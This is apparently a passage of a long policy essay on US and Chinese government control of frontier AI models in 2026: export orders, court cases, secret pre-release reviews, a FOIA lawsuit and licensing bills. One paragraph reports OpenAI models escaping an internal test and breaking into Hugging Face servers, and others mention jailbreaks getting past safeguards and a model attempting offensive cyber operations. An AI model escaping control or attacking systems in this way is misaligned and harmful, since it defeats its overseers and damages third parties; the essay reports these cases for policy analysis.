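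Using a model over the internet may not even count as an export, because the user sends a prompt and receives an answer while the model's weights stay on the company's servers. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau treated remote access to cloud software as outside export controls. In January 2026 the House passed a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that members thought the existing law did not cover it.

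Commerce could reply that foreign rivals can copy much of a model's ability by training their own models on its answers. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts this argument would succeed. Showing a foreigner in the United States a program's source code can count as an export, but supplying the compiled version does not, even though a skilled engineer can work back from it to the source code. Rozenshtein, who is more sympathetic to the government, argues that a model's answers might themselves be controlled technology if they contain information needed to build or use cyberattack tools. But he doubts that this would justify a blanket ban unless the model's filters were failing. The order's legal basis was arguable but untested.

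### What a court could still hear

Normally an American company can ask a court to strike down a federal agency's decision as "arbitrary and capricious", for example because the agency ignored important evidence. Section 4821 of the U.S. Code's *Title 50—War and National Defense* removes that option for most export-control decisions. It exempts them from the parts of the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions, that cover public comment on rules, formal hearings and judicial review. Congress included a similar exemption in the previous export law, passed in 1979, and according to the National Academies, no other major export-control statute had one.

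The exemption does not cover the hearing that a company can demand before it pays a civil penalty. It also does not cover the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist can request an is-informed letter, though the government may have other grounds for withholding it. Nor does the exemption mention the Constitution, and the Supreme Court held in *Webster v. Doe* (1988) that Congress must be clear if it means to stop courts from hearing constitutional claims. Anthropic could therefore still have argued that Lutnick was punishing it for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment, or had denied it the fair procedure that the Fifth Amendment requires. It could also have argued that he had exceeded the powers Congress gave him, although courts rarely accept that argument outside the ordinary review process. If the case depended on classified evidence, the bureau's rules would have allowed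 the government to show it only to the judge.

Anthropic did not sue over the letter, but one of its customers, Legion LegalTech, did. The Californian company makes software for lawyers, and its developers in Canada could no longer use Fable 5. On 23 June it asked a federal court in Washington to set the order aside, arguing among other things that Commerce had exceeded its authority. A week later Lutnick lifted the controls, which left little for a judge to block. When reporters asked Anthropic about the suit, it pointed to an earlier statement that it was "grateful to the administration". A company that needs its product back within days, and may need the same officials' approval for the next one, has good reason to negotiate instead of suing.

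Congress asked questions but could not act in time either. On 18 June, two Democrats and two Republicans in the House sent Lutnick a letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), with twelve questions. They asked what tests the order was based on, whether rival models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access.

Jeffrey Kessler, the undersecretary who runs the bureau, testified at a House budget hearing in July. He said that no other department had reviewed the order and that none had to, S&P Global (2026) reported. The departments of State, Defense and Energy review applications for export licences, but need not approve is-informed letters. The bureau could therefore ban foreign access to the models on its own, although those three departments would have reviewed any application for an exception. Kessler would not confirm a report that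 Amazon's chief executive had complained to the White House, and said the order "wasn't based on a phone call". When members asked who had analysed the risk, he pointed to the testing centre.

### The Pentagon's blacklist goes to court

By June Anthropic was already in court with another part of the same administration. The company had let the Defense Department use Claude, except for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, demanded that it accept "all lawful uses" by 27 February 2026. After Anthropic refused, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, and Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers who might sabotage government systems. The legal publication Lawfare knew of no American company that had received the label before.

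Hegseth used two statutes, so the dispute went to two courts. In March, Judge Rita Lin in California temporarily blocked one designation and the president's ban. On 27 August, she ruled for Anthropic on almost every claim. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its public criticism, denied it a fair procedure and acted arbitrarily. The government's whole rationale was a four-page memorandum that officials wrote after two of the three measures it was meant to justify. Government lawyers conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other opaque AI model. Lin left the Pentagon free to choose another supplier.

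Anthropic did worse in Washington, where the federal appeals court was reviewing the second designation, made under a 2018 law on the security of government purchasing. The court refused to suspend the designation in April and upheld it by two votes to one on 25 September. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the secretary was responsible for balancing the risks of new technology, according to Krumins and Ligon's case summary *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gave the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, as Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026) reports. The case was still open in November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before* (2026) predicted that the full court would probably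 agree to rehear it. Until the full court decides, the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems under the second designation, despite Lin's ruling on the first.

These courts were slow and reached different results, but they did examine the government's reasons. If the letter about Fable 5 had rested on a similarly thin memorandum, Anthropic could not have used the ordinary review law to get a finding like Lin's that officials had acted arbitrarily. It would have had to prove something worse, such as retaliation.

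### Emergency measure or punishment

There is a case that the emergency was genuine. The warning came from Amazon, which had little to gain from a false alarm because it is a major investor in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. Anthropic itself had warned that Mythos was dangerous in the wrong hands. Officials also restored access once Anthropic had blocked the technique, as one would expect if the technique was the problem.

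In late June the government also asked OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, to limit the release of its new model, GPT-5.6, to government-approved organisations, according to Stratfor's *Trump Administration Asks OpenAI To Limit Release of Next Frontier Model* (2026). OpenAI agreed and called this a short-term step. The administration would have had no reason to ask if it only wanted to hurt Anthropic. But OpenAI received a request before releasing its model, whereas Anthropic received an order after release, with a threat of prosecution. OpenAI's cooperation wasn't entirely voluntary, though. Kessler told Congress that companies now knew the bureau had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate. A request like this is even harder to challenge than a letter, because there is no formal decision for a court to review.

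Other evidence suggests that the order was a punishment. Officials reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with comparable abilities. Hegseth celebrated the order and said it vindicated his decision to throw Anthropic out of the Pentagon. A person close to the company told Reuters that the government had tested Fable 5 before its release and approved it. According to Anthropic, researchers at the testing centre later agreed that its old and new safeguards were both extraordinarily strong, which makes it hard to see why the old ones justified a worldwide shutdown. *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models* (Kahn, 2026) reported that even Dean Ball, who had briefly worked on AI policy for the administration, could not tell whether the order was an attack on Anthropic or extreme caution about national security.

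The order probably had more than one cause. Officials seem to have had a real worry, and bad relations with Anthropic may have made them less willing to believe its reply. Retaliation is also possible, but the evidence for it is weaker than in the Pentagon case.

Several documents could settle much of this. Records of the calls on 12 June would show whether officials asked for a fix first, as Sacks says, and how long they gave Anthropic to respond. Amazon's report would let independent experts judge how serious the jailbreak was. Evidence that the government tested rival models before sending the letter and found Fable 5 uniquely dangerous would greatly strengthen the emergency reading. Internal messages about Anthropic's politics or its lawsuit would strengthen the other reading.

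Lin could assess motive in the Pentagon case partly because the government had to give her the file behind its decision. Export controls are exempt from the part of the Administrative Procedure Act that normally requires agencies to produce such a file. A judge hearing a constitutional claim could still order the government to disclose the records, and a congressional committee could subpoena them.

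## Secret government reviews of AI models and the fight to see the rules

Ten days before the Commerce Department took Anthropic's two models offline, President Trump signed an order under which developers would show the government their most capable models before releasing them. Officials finished writing the rules by the end of July and went over them with several AI companies, but have refused to make them public. Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, has been trying to obtain them in court since September.

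### What the order set up

Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, published in the Federal Register as *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the government's civilian cyber defence agency sixty days to produce a classified process for measuring how good AI models are at cyber operations. The process must include a threshold above which a model counts as a "covered frontier model". The NSA's director decides which models are covered, in consultation with White House advisers and other security officials.

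The other was a voluntary framework. A developer could ask the government whether a new model was over the threshold. If it was, the developer could give officials access for up to 30 days before passing the model to "trusted partners", whom the two sides would choose together. A bank or a power company could then use the model to find security flaws in its systems before criminals had it. Trump set no limit on how long the partners could have the model before the public did, so the wait for public release could be longer than 30 days.

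The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order leaves "covered frontier model" undefined. It adds that the reviews could miss dangerous models if a major developer stays out, if officials draw the criteria narrowly or if 30 days is too short.

The order expressly does not authorise a mandatory licence, and according to Just Security, Trump could not lawfully have imposed one without a statute. It also gives nobody a right to sue, so a developer that disagreed with the NSA's director could not base a case on it. Critics nonetheless call the scheme a licensing system. *What Should Be Done* (2026), a post from the think tank Foundation for American Innovation, describes it as involuntary in practice, citing the shutdown of Fable 5 and the limits on GPT-5.6. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created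 a De Facto Licensing System* calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The critics have a point about the largest American developers, which had just seen how quickly Commerce could shut down a model. But no developer is publicly known to have refused a review, so outsiders can only guess what would happen to one that did.

Trump also told the Treasury to form a clearinghouse for software flaws, which the White House announced on 14 July as GOLD EAGLE. Companies that scan the same software with similar models will find many of the same flaws, so GOLD EAGLE is meant to coordinate the scanning, confirm that the flaws are real and decide which patches should go out first. Protect Democracy's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (2026), a brief from its lawsuit, objects that the White House did not disclose the participating companies, their terms or the programme's legal authority.

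The clearinghouse relies on a 2015 law that shields companies from liability when they share information about cyber threats. That protection was due to expire on 30 September, and a senior official said that without renewal "this effort is fundamentally challenged". According to Protect Democracy, members of Congress therefore had to decide whether to keep the programme going without having seen its terms.

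### The testing centre stops publishing

A week after Trump signed the order, the Wall Street Journal reported that the White House was reining in CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre. Officials had reportedly told the centre to stop publishing its findings on frontier models.

Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected in a letter of 26 June (Senator Budd's office, 2026). He addressed it to Sean Cairncross and Michael Kratsios at the White House and only copied in Lutnick at Commerce, presumably because he thought the White House was giving the orders. Budd was sympathetic to the administration and agreed that foreign adversaries might steal American technology and that the NSA's expertise was critical. But he argued that other researchers build on published findings, and that the centre's reports on the Chinese developer DeepSeek had helped American businesses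 avoid unsafe models. He asked the White House to let the centre work alongside the NSA and, "to the extent possible", publish its research.

The halt is hard to defend in the case of the DeepSeek reports. DeepSeek had already released the models for anyone to download, so the centre had no American company's unreleased product to protect. The halt was also incomplete, since the centre's joint findings with UK AISI on another Chinese model, Kimi K3, came out.

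### Rules for invited companies

On 3 August an unnamed White House official told reporters that the voluntary framework was finished. The official would not describe its contents. Just because things were unclassified, the official said, "that doesn't mean we are going to broadcast them to everyone". Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026) quotes the remark as evidence that the framework is not classified.

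The next day White House staff went through the framework with OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Nvidia and other invited companies. Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies would learn the details, and that Trump's order did not require officials to publish them.

People briefed on the meetings gave reporters an outline of the framework, which Protect Democracy later summarised for the court. The framework covers only closed models, whose developers keep the weights private, with advanced capabilities that could endanger national security. It apparently does not clearly define those capabilities or that danger. During the 30 days, the model sits in a high-security environment that logs all access, and even the company's employees face restrictions on using it. Officials from several parts of the administration carry out the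 review, which recreates Bovens's problem of many hands.

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, called the secrecy "baffling", Fortune (2026) reported. The Washington Examiner opinion article *The White House gave Big Tech an AI cheat sheet* credited the administration with good intentions but objected that a few large companies could now work to standards their rivals had never seen. According to the technology site TNW, critics who agreed on little else about AI policy wrote in September that the government had a fundamental responsibility to share how it reviews frontier models.

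Foreign governments also lacked information about the framework. In mid-October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) still listed as unknown whether the framework stops developers from sharing models with other governments. The answer is important to UK AISI, which depends on American companies for early access to most of the models it tests.

### The lawsuit

The Freedom of Information Act lets anyone ask a federal agency for its records. The agency must release them unless they fall under one of nine exemptions. If only part of a document is exempt, the agency must release the rest where it can reasonably separate the two. If the agency refuses, the requester can sue. The agency then has to justify its refusal to a judge, who may read the documents in private.

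On 7 August Protect Democracy sent its *Combined FOIA Requests* (2026) to the Office of the National Cyber Director, the White House science office, the Treasury and the Commerce bureau that controls exports. It asked each of them for the framework's text, the names of the companies involved and the legal authority for the reviews, and for much the same information about GOLD EAGLE. The group also raised the possibility of favouritism, citing press reports that Trump took a close interest in how much companies gave to his political causes. It offered no evidence that a donation had affected a decision about an AI model, but complained that nobody could check whether one had.

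By the end of August no agency had released anything. The cyber director's office had said it would need more than the usual twenty working days because of limited resources. Protect Democracy sued on 1 September and asked the court for a quick order, arguing that new models were going through the reviews every few weeks and that the records would soon be out of date. It said it was not seeking classified information, and its requests left out the benchmarks and thresholds. Trump's order classifies the benchmarking process but does not mention classifying the framework.

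The White House science office responded within two weeks with 132 pages, which Protect Democracy passed to Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry. Marcus (2026) reported in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed* that officials had redacted nearly all of the pages. The documents showed almost nothing except that Kratsios and the government's chief technology officer, Ethan Klein, had taken part in the discussions.

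In mid-September Protect Democracy narrowed its request to the framework, the GOLD EAGLE terms given to companies, the documents naming trusted partners, and records of the legal authority. On 30 October the cyber director's office, answering for all four agencies, refused to release anything it had found. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) reports that the office had found 30 records, totaling 60 pages, and said it could not reasonably separate out any passage for release.

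The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* described this as a refusal despite a September agreement. That agreement seems to have covered which records to look for and by when, and a deadline for answering does not oblige an agency to release records it considers exempt. When Bot Mutiny reported on the refusal on 6 November, it had found no court ruling on the government's reasons.

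### Whether the exemptions fit

An agency that withholds records in a case like this has to list them and give its reasons, in what lawyers call a Vaughn index, after a 1973 case. A reader can learn more from the October index than from the 132 redacted pages. It has three kinds of record:

- The framework is a seven-page document called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models", dated 31 July. The government withheld it under Exemptions 1, 3 and 5.
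- A seven-page draft of the executive order, dated 24 May, includes discussion of legal authority between the cyber director's office and the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel. The government withheld it under Exemption 5.
- Another 28 records, nearly all of them emails, told AI developers which trusted partners could have a covered model early. The government withheld these under Exemptions 1, 3 and 4.

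The emails begin on 25 June, five weeks before the date on the framework, so officials were choosing trusted partners before they had finished the rules. The index contains no terms for GOLD EAGLE.

Exemption 1 protects properly classified information about national defence or foreign policy. Judges usually defer to officials on such questions, so this may be the government's strongest argument. But the argument is hard to reconcile with the official's remark in August, and with the meetings at which staff from several companies went over the framework. The official may have been imprecise, or the document may contain a classified passage. Officials may also have classified it later, which the rules allow in some circumstances. Even then, at least some of the seven pages of procedure would probably be safe to release.

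Exemption 3 applies when another statute requires secrecy. The government cites the 2015 law on sharing cyber threat information, which protects what companies hand over. That law less clearly covers rules the government wrote itself.

The government has a stronger case under Exemption 4, which protects trade secrets and confidential business information from outside government. It says it took the names of the trusted partners from confidential customer lists, which most companies would not want published.

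Exemption 5 covers internal deliberation, legal advice and communications with the president. It fits the draft order well but the framework poorly, because courts have long refused to let agencies treat rules they have adopted and are applying as deliberation. The privilege for presidential communications is broader and can cover finished documents. Still, a text that White House staff went through with Nvidia's employees is very different from confidential advice to the president.

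The government cited the draft order as its record of the legal authority for both programmes. The published order invokes only the president's general powers under the Constitution and the laws. Those powers may well allow the government to invite companies to cooperate, but they would not allow it to compel them. The missing legal explanation matters most if the critics are right that the reviews are mandatory in practice.

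### Why keep a test secret, and why publish it

Officials have said little in public to defend the secrecy, but there is a good case for it. Suppose the NSA finds that a new model can break into a common type of router, and that a certain way of phrasing the request gets past its safeguards. Publishing that finding would show any criminal with a subscription how to do the same. Test questions also lose their value once they are public, because developers can train their models on them, either deliberately or by accident when they collect text from the internet.

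The reviews also involve unreleased products, and a company may decline a voluntary review if it expects its designs, customers or launch dates to leak. The Congressional Research Service notes that putting sensitive details about models into federal systems already makes those systems a target for attackers.

The worry that developers will train their models to the test is a reason to hide the benchmarks from them, but it does not justify letting developers read the framework while keeping it from the public.

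But outsiders cannot catch the mistakes that secret testers make. If the NSA's benchmarks missed a class of attack, an independent researcher who knew about that class could not notice the gap. Protect Democracy points to an incident in July, when OpenAI models escaped from an internal test and broke into servers at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Within about six weeks, OpenAI had published a 37-page report, and two independent groups, METR and Redwood Research, had reconstructed the attack from roughly 1,300 records of what the AI agents did. Outside evaluators still cannot tell whether the government's reviews would look for such behaviour.

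This comparison slightly favors the companies, because OpenAI invited the investigators and was explaining an incident that was already over. But it shows that a detailed account of an AI-driven attack can come out quickly.

Favouritism may be harder to detect than error. A bank whose chief executive is friendly with the president might become a trusted partner and get a month to search its systems with a new model, while a competitor does not. Without published criteria, the competitor cannot tell whether officials chose the other bank for security reasons or as a favour, and an official who chose honestly cannot prove it.

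Secrecy also makes it harder for Congress and the courts to intervene. Protect Democracy told the court that Congress cannot oversee programmes whose terms it has not seen, and that judges "cannot review action they cannot identify". This is an advocate's argument, but the Pentagon case supports it. Judge Lin had the officials' memorandum to examine in that case, whereas a company that never learns which criterion it failed has nothing to challenge in court.

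### What has to stay secret

The reasons for secrecy are much stronger for some parts of a review than for others, and strongest for the test questions and the details of how to exploit a flaw. Even so, the questions need protection only until the testers retire them, and the exploit details only until the people who run the affected software have had a fair chance to patch it.

There is some reason to keep review results secret before a model's release, because even the fact that the NSA considers the model dangerous could move the company's share price or help a competitor. Much of that reason disappears after release. Developers already publish summaries of some outside testers' findings, and CAISI did something similar for DeepSeek's models. Disclosing that a model's safeguards failed against a certain kind of attack gives an attacker little help if the wording that defeated them is left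 out.

The criteria include a numerical threshold and a set of procedures. Officials have some reason to keep the exact threshold vague, because a developer who knew it could tune a model to score just below it. It is hard to think of a similar reason to hide who conducts a review, what a trusted partner must show or how a developer can object. Knowing that a partner must, say, run a power grid does not help anyone attack the grid. If the press accounts are right, the seven-page framework is mostly procedure, so most of it should be public.

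The press has already named several of the participating developers. The trusted partners have a better claim to anonymity because they are customers, and thieves might target anyone with early access to a dangerous model. The government could still publish the partners' number and industries, and name them once the model is on general sale.

None of the security or commercial reasons for secrecy applies to the legal authority for the reviews. Lawyers' advice to the White House may be privileged, but officials could name the law they rely on without releasing that advice.

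### Between secrecy and publication

Publishing test results after a delay would solve part of the problem. Security researchers who find a flaw in a company's software commonly give it a fixed period, often 90 days, before they publish. CAISI could release its results on a similar timetable, with an extension if a flaw remained unpatched. But developers now release models so often that the public would frequently be reading about models that had already been replaced. Delayed results would be enough to learn whether the tests work, but they would come much too late for anyone to contest a decision to hold a model back.

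A redacted summary can appear sooner. It might give the model's name, the dangers that officials tested for, their conclusion and who reached it. But the officials under scrutiny decide what to black out, as the 132 pages from September show, so someone independent needs to be able to compare the summary with the original. The judge in the present lawsuit could do that, but few reviews will reach a judge.

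Congress already has committees that handle classified programmes. The NSA could send them every review, the list of partners and the reasons for choosing those partners. Members could then look for patterns and threaten to withhold money. But they could not easily tell voters what they had found, and they might go easy on a president of their own party, though Budd's letter suggests that some would at least ask questions.

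Inspectors general, the internal watchdogs of federal departments, could investigate more thoroughly. An inspector with full access could take twenty reviews, check whether similar models and companies were treated alike, and publish only the answer. This seems a better way to detect favouritism than a summary of any single review. The NSA, the Treasury and Commerce all have inspectors general, but the White House offices that helped to write the framework do not, so Congress would have to create one or extend the authority of an existing one. It would also have to give the inspector stronger protection from dismissal, since Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general in January 2025.

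An inspector's report a year later would not help a company that officials had just rejected as a trusted partner, or a developer whose launch they had just delayed. Those companies need written reasons and an official outside the review who can overturn the decision. The government can keep both the reasons and the appeal confidential, and it would not have to publish any test questions.

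## Licensing regulators: China's approval system and the bills before the US Congress

The June export order suspended models already on sale, and the White House's reviews are officially voluntary, so neither was quite a licence that a developer must have before release. China has had something close to such a licence for public AI services since 2023. By December 2026, members of the US Congress had proposed three bills that would give the government a specific statutory power to block a model.

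### When silence means no

A developer that must disclose information can act as soon as it has published it. One that must undergo a test can usually act once the test is over, unless somebody with authority steps in. A developer that needs a licence has to wait for approval, so an unread application stops it just as a refusal would.

The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a framework centred on compulsory government testing of models before release. The testers could not block a model, and if they missed their deadline, the developer could release it anyway. The institute concluded that the requirement would be binding only to the extent that the testing centre had enough staff to keep up. Under a licensing system, a staff shortage would instead delay developers, who would have to wait for approval before releasing a model.

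American drug law uses both defaults. A company may start testing a new drug on people thirty days after the Food and Drug Administration receives its application, unless the agency puts the trial on hold. To sell the drug, the company has to wait for approval, however long that takes.

Suppose a twelve-person company has trained a model that reads medical scans, and has enough money to last nine months. It applies for a licence in January. In March the regulator asks for more tests, in June it wants the results in another format, and in August a new official takes over the file. By October the company has closed. The regulator never refused the licence, so the company had no decision to appeal. An American court can order an agency to end an unreasonable delay, but the company could easily run out of money before the lawsuit ended. A large developer facing the same delay would still earn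 money from the model it already sold.

A licensing regulator can acquire influence over matters that nobody gave it power to decide, even if its officials act in good faith. Officials are safer asking for another test, because they may have to explain to Congress why they approved a model that later helped an attacker, while if they hold up a harmless model for six months, only the applicant complains. Applicants who expect to be back next year also have good reason to please officials in ways the law does not require, such as withdrawing a feature they dislike.

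### China's filing system

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, and six other agencies issued interim measures on generative AI services, which took effect that August. Providers must pass a security assessment and file their algorithms with the regulator if they offer the mainland public a service that could shape public opinion or mobilise people. The measures do not cover companies that develop or use models without offering them to the mainland public. A company that builds an app on another provider's approved model normally goes through a lighter registration with a provincial office.

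In China, a company is not supposed to launch a public chatbot until officials have tested it and accepted the company's filing. Officials call the process a filing rather than a licence, which suggests that the company is only notifying them.

In February 2024, China's cybersecurity standards committee issued a technical document setting out what the assessment should cover, which became a national standard in 2025. It lists 31 risks, grouped by type. The first group, violations of "core socialist values", includes inciting subversion of state power, damaging the country's image, terrorism and pornography. The other groups cover discrimination, commercial wrongs such as stealing trade secrets, violations of people's rights, and unreliable answers in sensitive fields such as medicine.

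The company has to write at least 2,000 test questions, and at least 90 per cent of the model's answers to a random sample of 1,000 or more must be acceptable. There must also be at least 500 questions that the model should refuse, of which it must refuse at least 95 per cent, and at least 500 that it should answer, of which it may refuse no more than 5 per cent. The questions it should answer include some about China's political system, history and national heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its chatbot refuse to discuss politics.

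In July 2024 the Financial Times reported that CAC officials were testing models from both large companies and start-ups. An employee of one company in Hangzhou told the newspaper that its model had failed the first time for reasons that were not very clear. The company asked its peers what might have gone wrong, made adjustments and passed on the second attempt, after several months. China's written rules on filing algorithms give officials thirty working days and require them to explain a refusal when documents are missing. They do not require an explanation when a company's documents are complete but officials object to its chatbot's answer about history.

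The CAC reports that 302 services had completed the national filing by the end of 2024 and 611 by November 2025, so approval is evidently attainable. But the regulator publishes the services it has accepted and not those it has rejected, so these figures don't show how many applicants failed or gave up.

The interim measures create no special appeal, but a company could use China's general administrative law to ask for reconsideration and then go to court. The central CAC would reconsider its own decisions. It is also unclear how far the protections in China's licensing law, such as written reasons for a refusal, apply to what officials call a filing. Both the judges and the CAC answer to the Communist Party. The CAC is the office of the party's cyberspace commission under a second name, and its directors have also served as deputy heads of the party's propaganda department. The answers to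 the four questions about appointment, visibility, explanation and reversal therefore nearly all depend on the party.

Much of this is specific to China, including the list of political offences, party control of the courts and the exclusion of most foreign chatbots, which leaves users with few alternatives to the approved ones. The guesswork in Hangzhou is less specific to China, because any regulator that tests models against partly secret questions may leave applicants unsure why they failed. A government that must approve every public chatbot can also easily add a political question to the test. In the United States, a developer refused a licence on political grounds could at least argue before independent judges that the refusal violated the First Amendment.

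China's experience is weaker evidence about licences that target catastrophic risks. Its approval system works, but it mainly assesses what chatbots tell the public. It did not stop Moonshot AI from building Kimi K3, a model whose safeguards failed to prevent it from attempting offensive cyber operations.

### Three bills in Congress

According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), all three American bills would create a new regulator in the Commerce Department, have advanced models evaluated and let the government block dangerous ones. The bills would not override stronger state laws. None had passed by early December, and any that have not passed when the current Congress ends in January will lapse.

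The MONITOR Act is the only bill Hashim and colleagues describe as a full licensing regime. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on 3 December, according to Targeted News Service. Developers would need approval before releasing an advanced model, and independent verification organisations, rather than government staff, would do the testing. Hashim and colleagues think the bill would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does.

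The release of GPT-5.6 supports that comparison. When OpenAI limited the model to a preview at the government's request, its chief executive, Sam Altman, called it "bad news" and said the company was working with officials towards a general release. Axios reported a "green light" from the administration on 8 July, according to the Center for American Progress. OpenAI had waited for permission even though no statute required it to. Schiff's bill would at least make the requirement official, and a developer can challenge an official refusal more easily than a request. But because the bill would bar the release of a model without approval, it needs deadlines and a quick appeal more than the other two bills do.

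The revised FRONTIER Act, from Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, is the least prescriptive. It has no binding federal safety standards, and a release would go ahead unless the government intervened. Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, introduced the original bill in July with Trahan as a cosponsor. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists that bill as pending in committee. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

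The July bill developed from the Great American AI Act, a draft that would have moved the testing centre out of its parent institute. IAPP's *A view from DC* stresses that the earlier draft was not a licensing scheme, because it relied on private audits and gave no federal agency a veto. The July bill added a veto for emergencies. The commentary *Congress moves at tech pace* called the new bill "a visibility bill at heart", but with "a big stick attached".

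The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), as Obernolte and Trahan first proposed it, would create an Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The commerce secretary would appoint the Under Secretary, apparently without the Senate confirmation that most under secretaries need. The Under Secretary would write the rules, and the secretary would issue emergency orders after consulting the Under Secretary.

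Under the July text, a risk is catastrophic if a model could materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion of damage, in a single incident. The incident must also be of a listed kind, such as the model helping someone build a biological weapon, carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's control. This is much more definite than anything in the June letter to Anthropic, but the definition of "imminent", which is used for emergencies, is looser than it sounds. It covers any catastrophic risk that is "present or impending", and since every existing risk is present, a determined secretary could argue that "imminent" adds very little.

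Lutnick might still have struggled to meet this standard in June. He would have needed to show how a jailbreak that exposed minor software flaws could plausibly lead to 50 casualties or $1 billion of damage. But one of Anthropic's best arguments would also have been weaker. The July text excludes risks from information that people can already find publicly somewhere other than an AI model. Anthropic could have pointed out that the flaws were already known, but the exclusion would not have applied just because GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7 could find them too.

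The July bill's procedures were a large improvement on those for export controls. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), from the Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan, describes an expedited hearing after an emergency order, at which the secretary would have to prove the case. A court could then review the order. The secretary would send Congress each order and a report every six months, and developers that disobeyed would face penalties. The Under Secretary would also have to invite public comment before making rules, which the export-control law does not require. These procedures would have given Anthropic a forum within days or weeks. But unless Congress also narrowed the export-control power, a secretary could avoid the hearing by sending a private letter under that power.

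Some of the regulator's work would remain hidden. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* (2026) notes that assessment reports given to the Under Secretary would be exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. The exemption would protect trade secrets, but it would also prevent a group like Protect Democracy from asking a judge to separate those secrets from the rest of the reports.

The July text guards against one kind of mission creep. Most of its duties fall on "large" frontier developers, defined as those that had more than $50 million in revenue and spent at least $1 billion on AI in the previous three years. The twelve-person company with the medical model would fall far below these thresholds. The Under Secretary may raise them but not lower them, so she could not gradually extend her authority to small companies. She might therefore also be unable to regulate a small company that learned to build dangerous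 models cheaply. And because a developer must meet both thresholds, a laboratory that had spent $5 billion but not yet sold anything would be exempt from these duties.

The office could also be too weak to do its job. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* argues that the bill does very little to establish the office, although the Under Secretary's tasks would include licensing the verification organisations, reading incident reports, reviewing the thresholds and advising on emergency orders. Three sets of rules would also be due within 180 days. An understaffed office is likely to rely on the developers and auditors it supervises, since they already have the experts.

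The SAFE AI Act goes furthest of the three proposals. It is the only bipartisan one, sponsored by Democrats Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs and Republican Celeste Maloy, and was still a discussion draft in early December. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before any use, including internal use. Models would have to meet government safety standards, and the commerce secretary could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous.

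The regulator could also limit how fast developers' models grew more capable and require a given level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues point out that this would in effect let it ban fully automated AI research. That would be an extraordinary power for a single office, because it would control what a company may research as well as what it may sell. An official worried about losing control of AI would want this power most, since an AI system that did its own research might become dangerous long before anyone proposed to release it.

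The Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes legislation with due process, civil penalties and "targeted emergency authority" over models that pose a serious and immediate danger. The secretary's emergency power would start almost immediately, but most of the other measures would take 18 months, so the secretary could halt a model before the regulator had finished the standards for judging it. One reason to start the power early is that a dangerous model may appear before the rules are ready. But the hearing and the appeal then need to be available from the same day, and it would help if every early order expired after, say, thirty days unless a judge extended it.

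### A regulator the president can dismiss

Someone who would not trust a commerce secretary with these powers might prefer an independent commission. For most of a century, Congress could create one by limiting the president's power to dismiss its members. The statute governing the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces competition and consumer law, allows a president to dismiss a commissioner only for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. The Supreme Court upheld this limit in *Humphrey's Executor v. United States* (1935).

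In March 2025 Trump dismissed Rebecca Slaughter, a Democratic commissioner, without alleging any of these. He said her continued service was inconsistent with his administration's priorities. Slaughter sued and won in the lower courts, but in September 2025 the Supreme Court, in *Trump v. Slaughter*, let the dismissal take effect while it considered the case. Three justices dissented. At oral argument that December, most justices seemed sympathetic to the president.

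Anyone designing an AI regulator now has to plan for a head whom the president can dismiss over a disagreement. The Supreme Court had already ruled in *Seila Law v. CFPB* (2020) that Congress could not protect the sole director of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau from such dismissal. The dispute over Slaughter extends the problem to commissions with several members. The justices have suggested that the Federal Reserve is different because of its unusual structure and history, but a new AI commission would have trouble claiming a similar structure or history.

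This changes less than it might seem for the three bills in Congress, because each puts its regulator in the Commerce Department, under a secretary whom the president can already dismiss at will. The White House removed Collin Burns from the testing centre after four days, and it could do much the same to the head of a licensing office. The consequences would be more serious, because a president who controlled the licence could delay a critic's model, or speed up approval of a friend's, without putting any instruction in writing.

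The democratic argument for this arrangement is that voters can punish a president for a bad AI policy, but not a commissioner with a fixed term. This argument is stronger for general policy than for individual licences, since few people will choose a president based on how the government treated one model.

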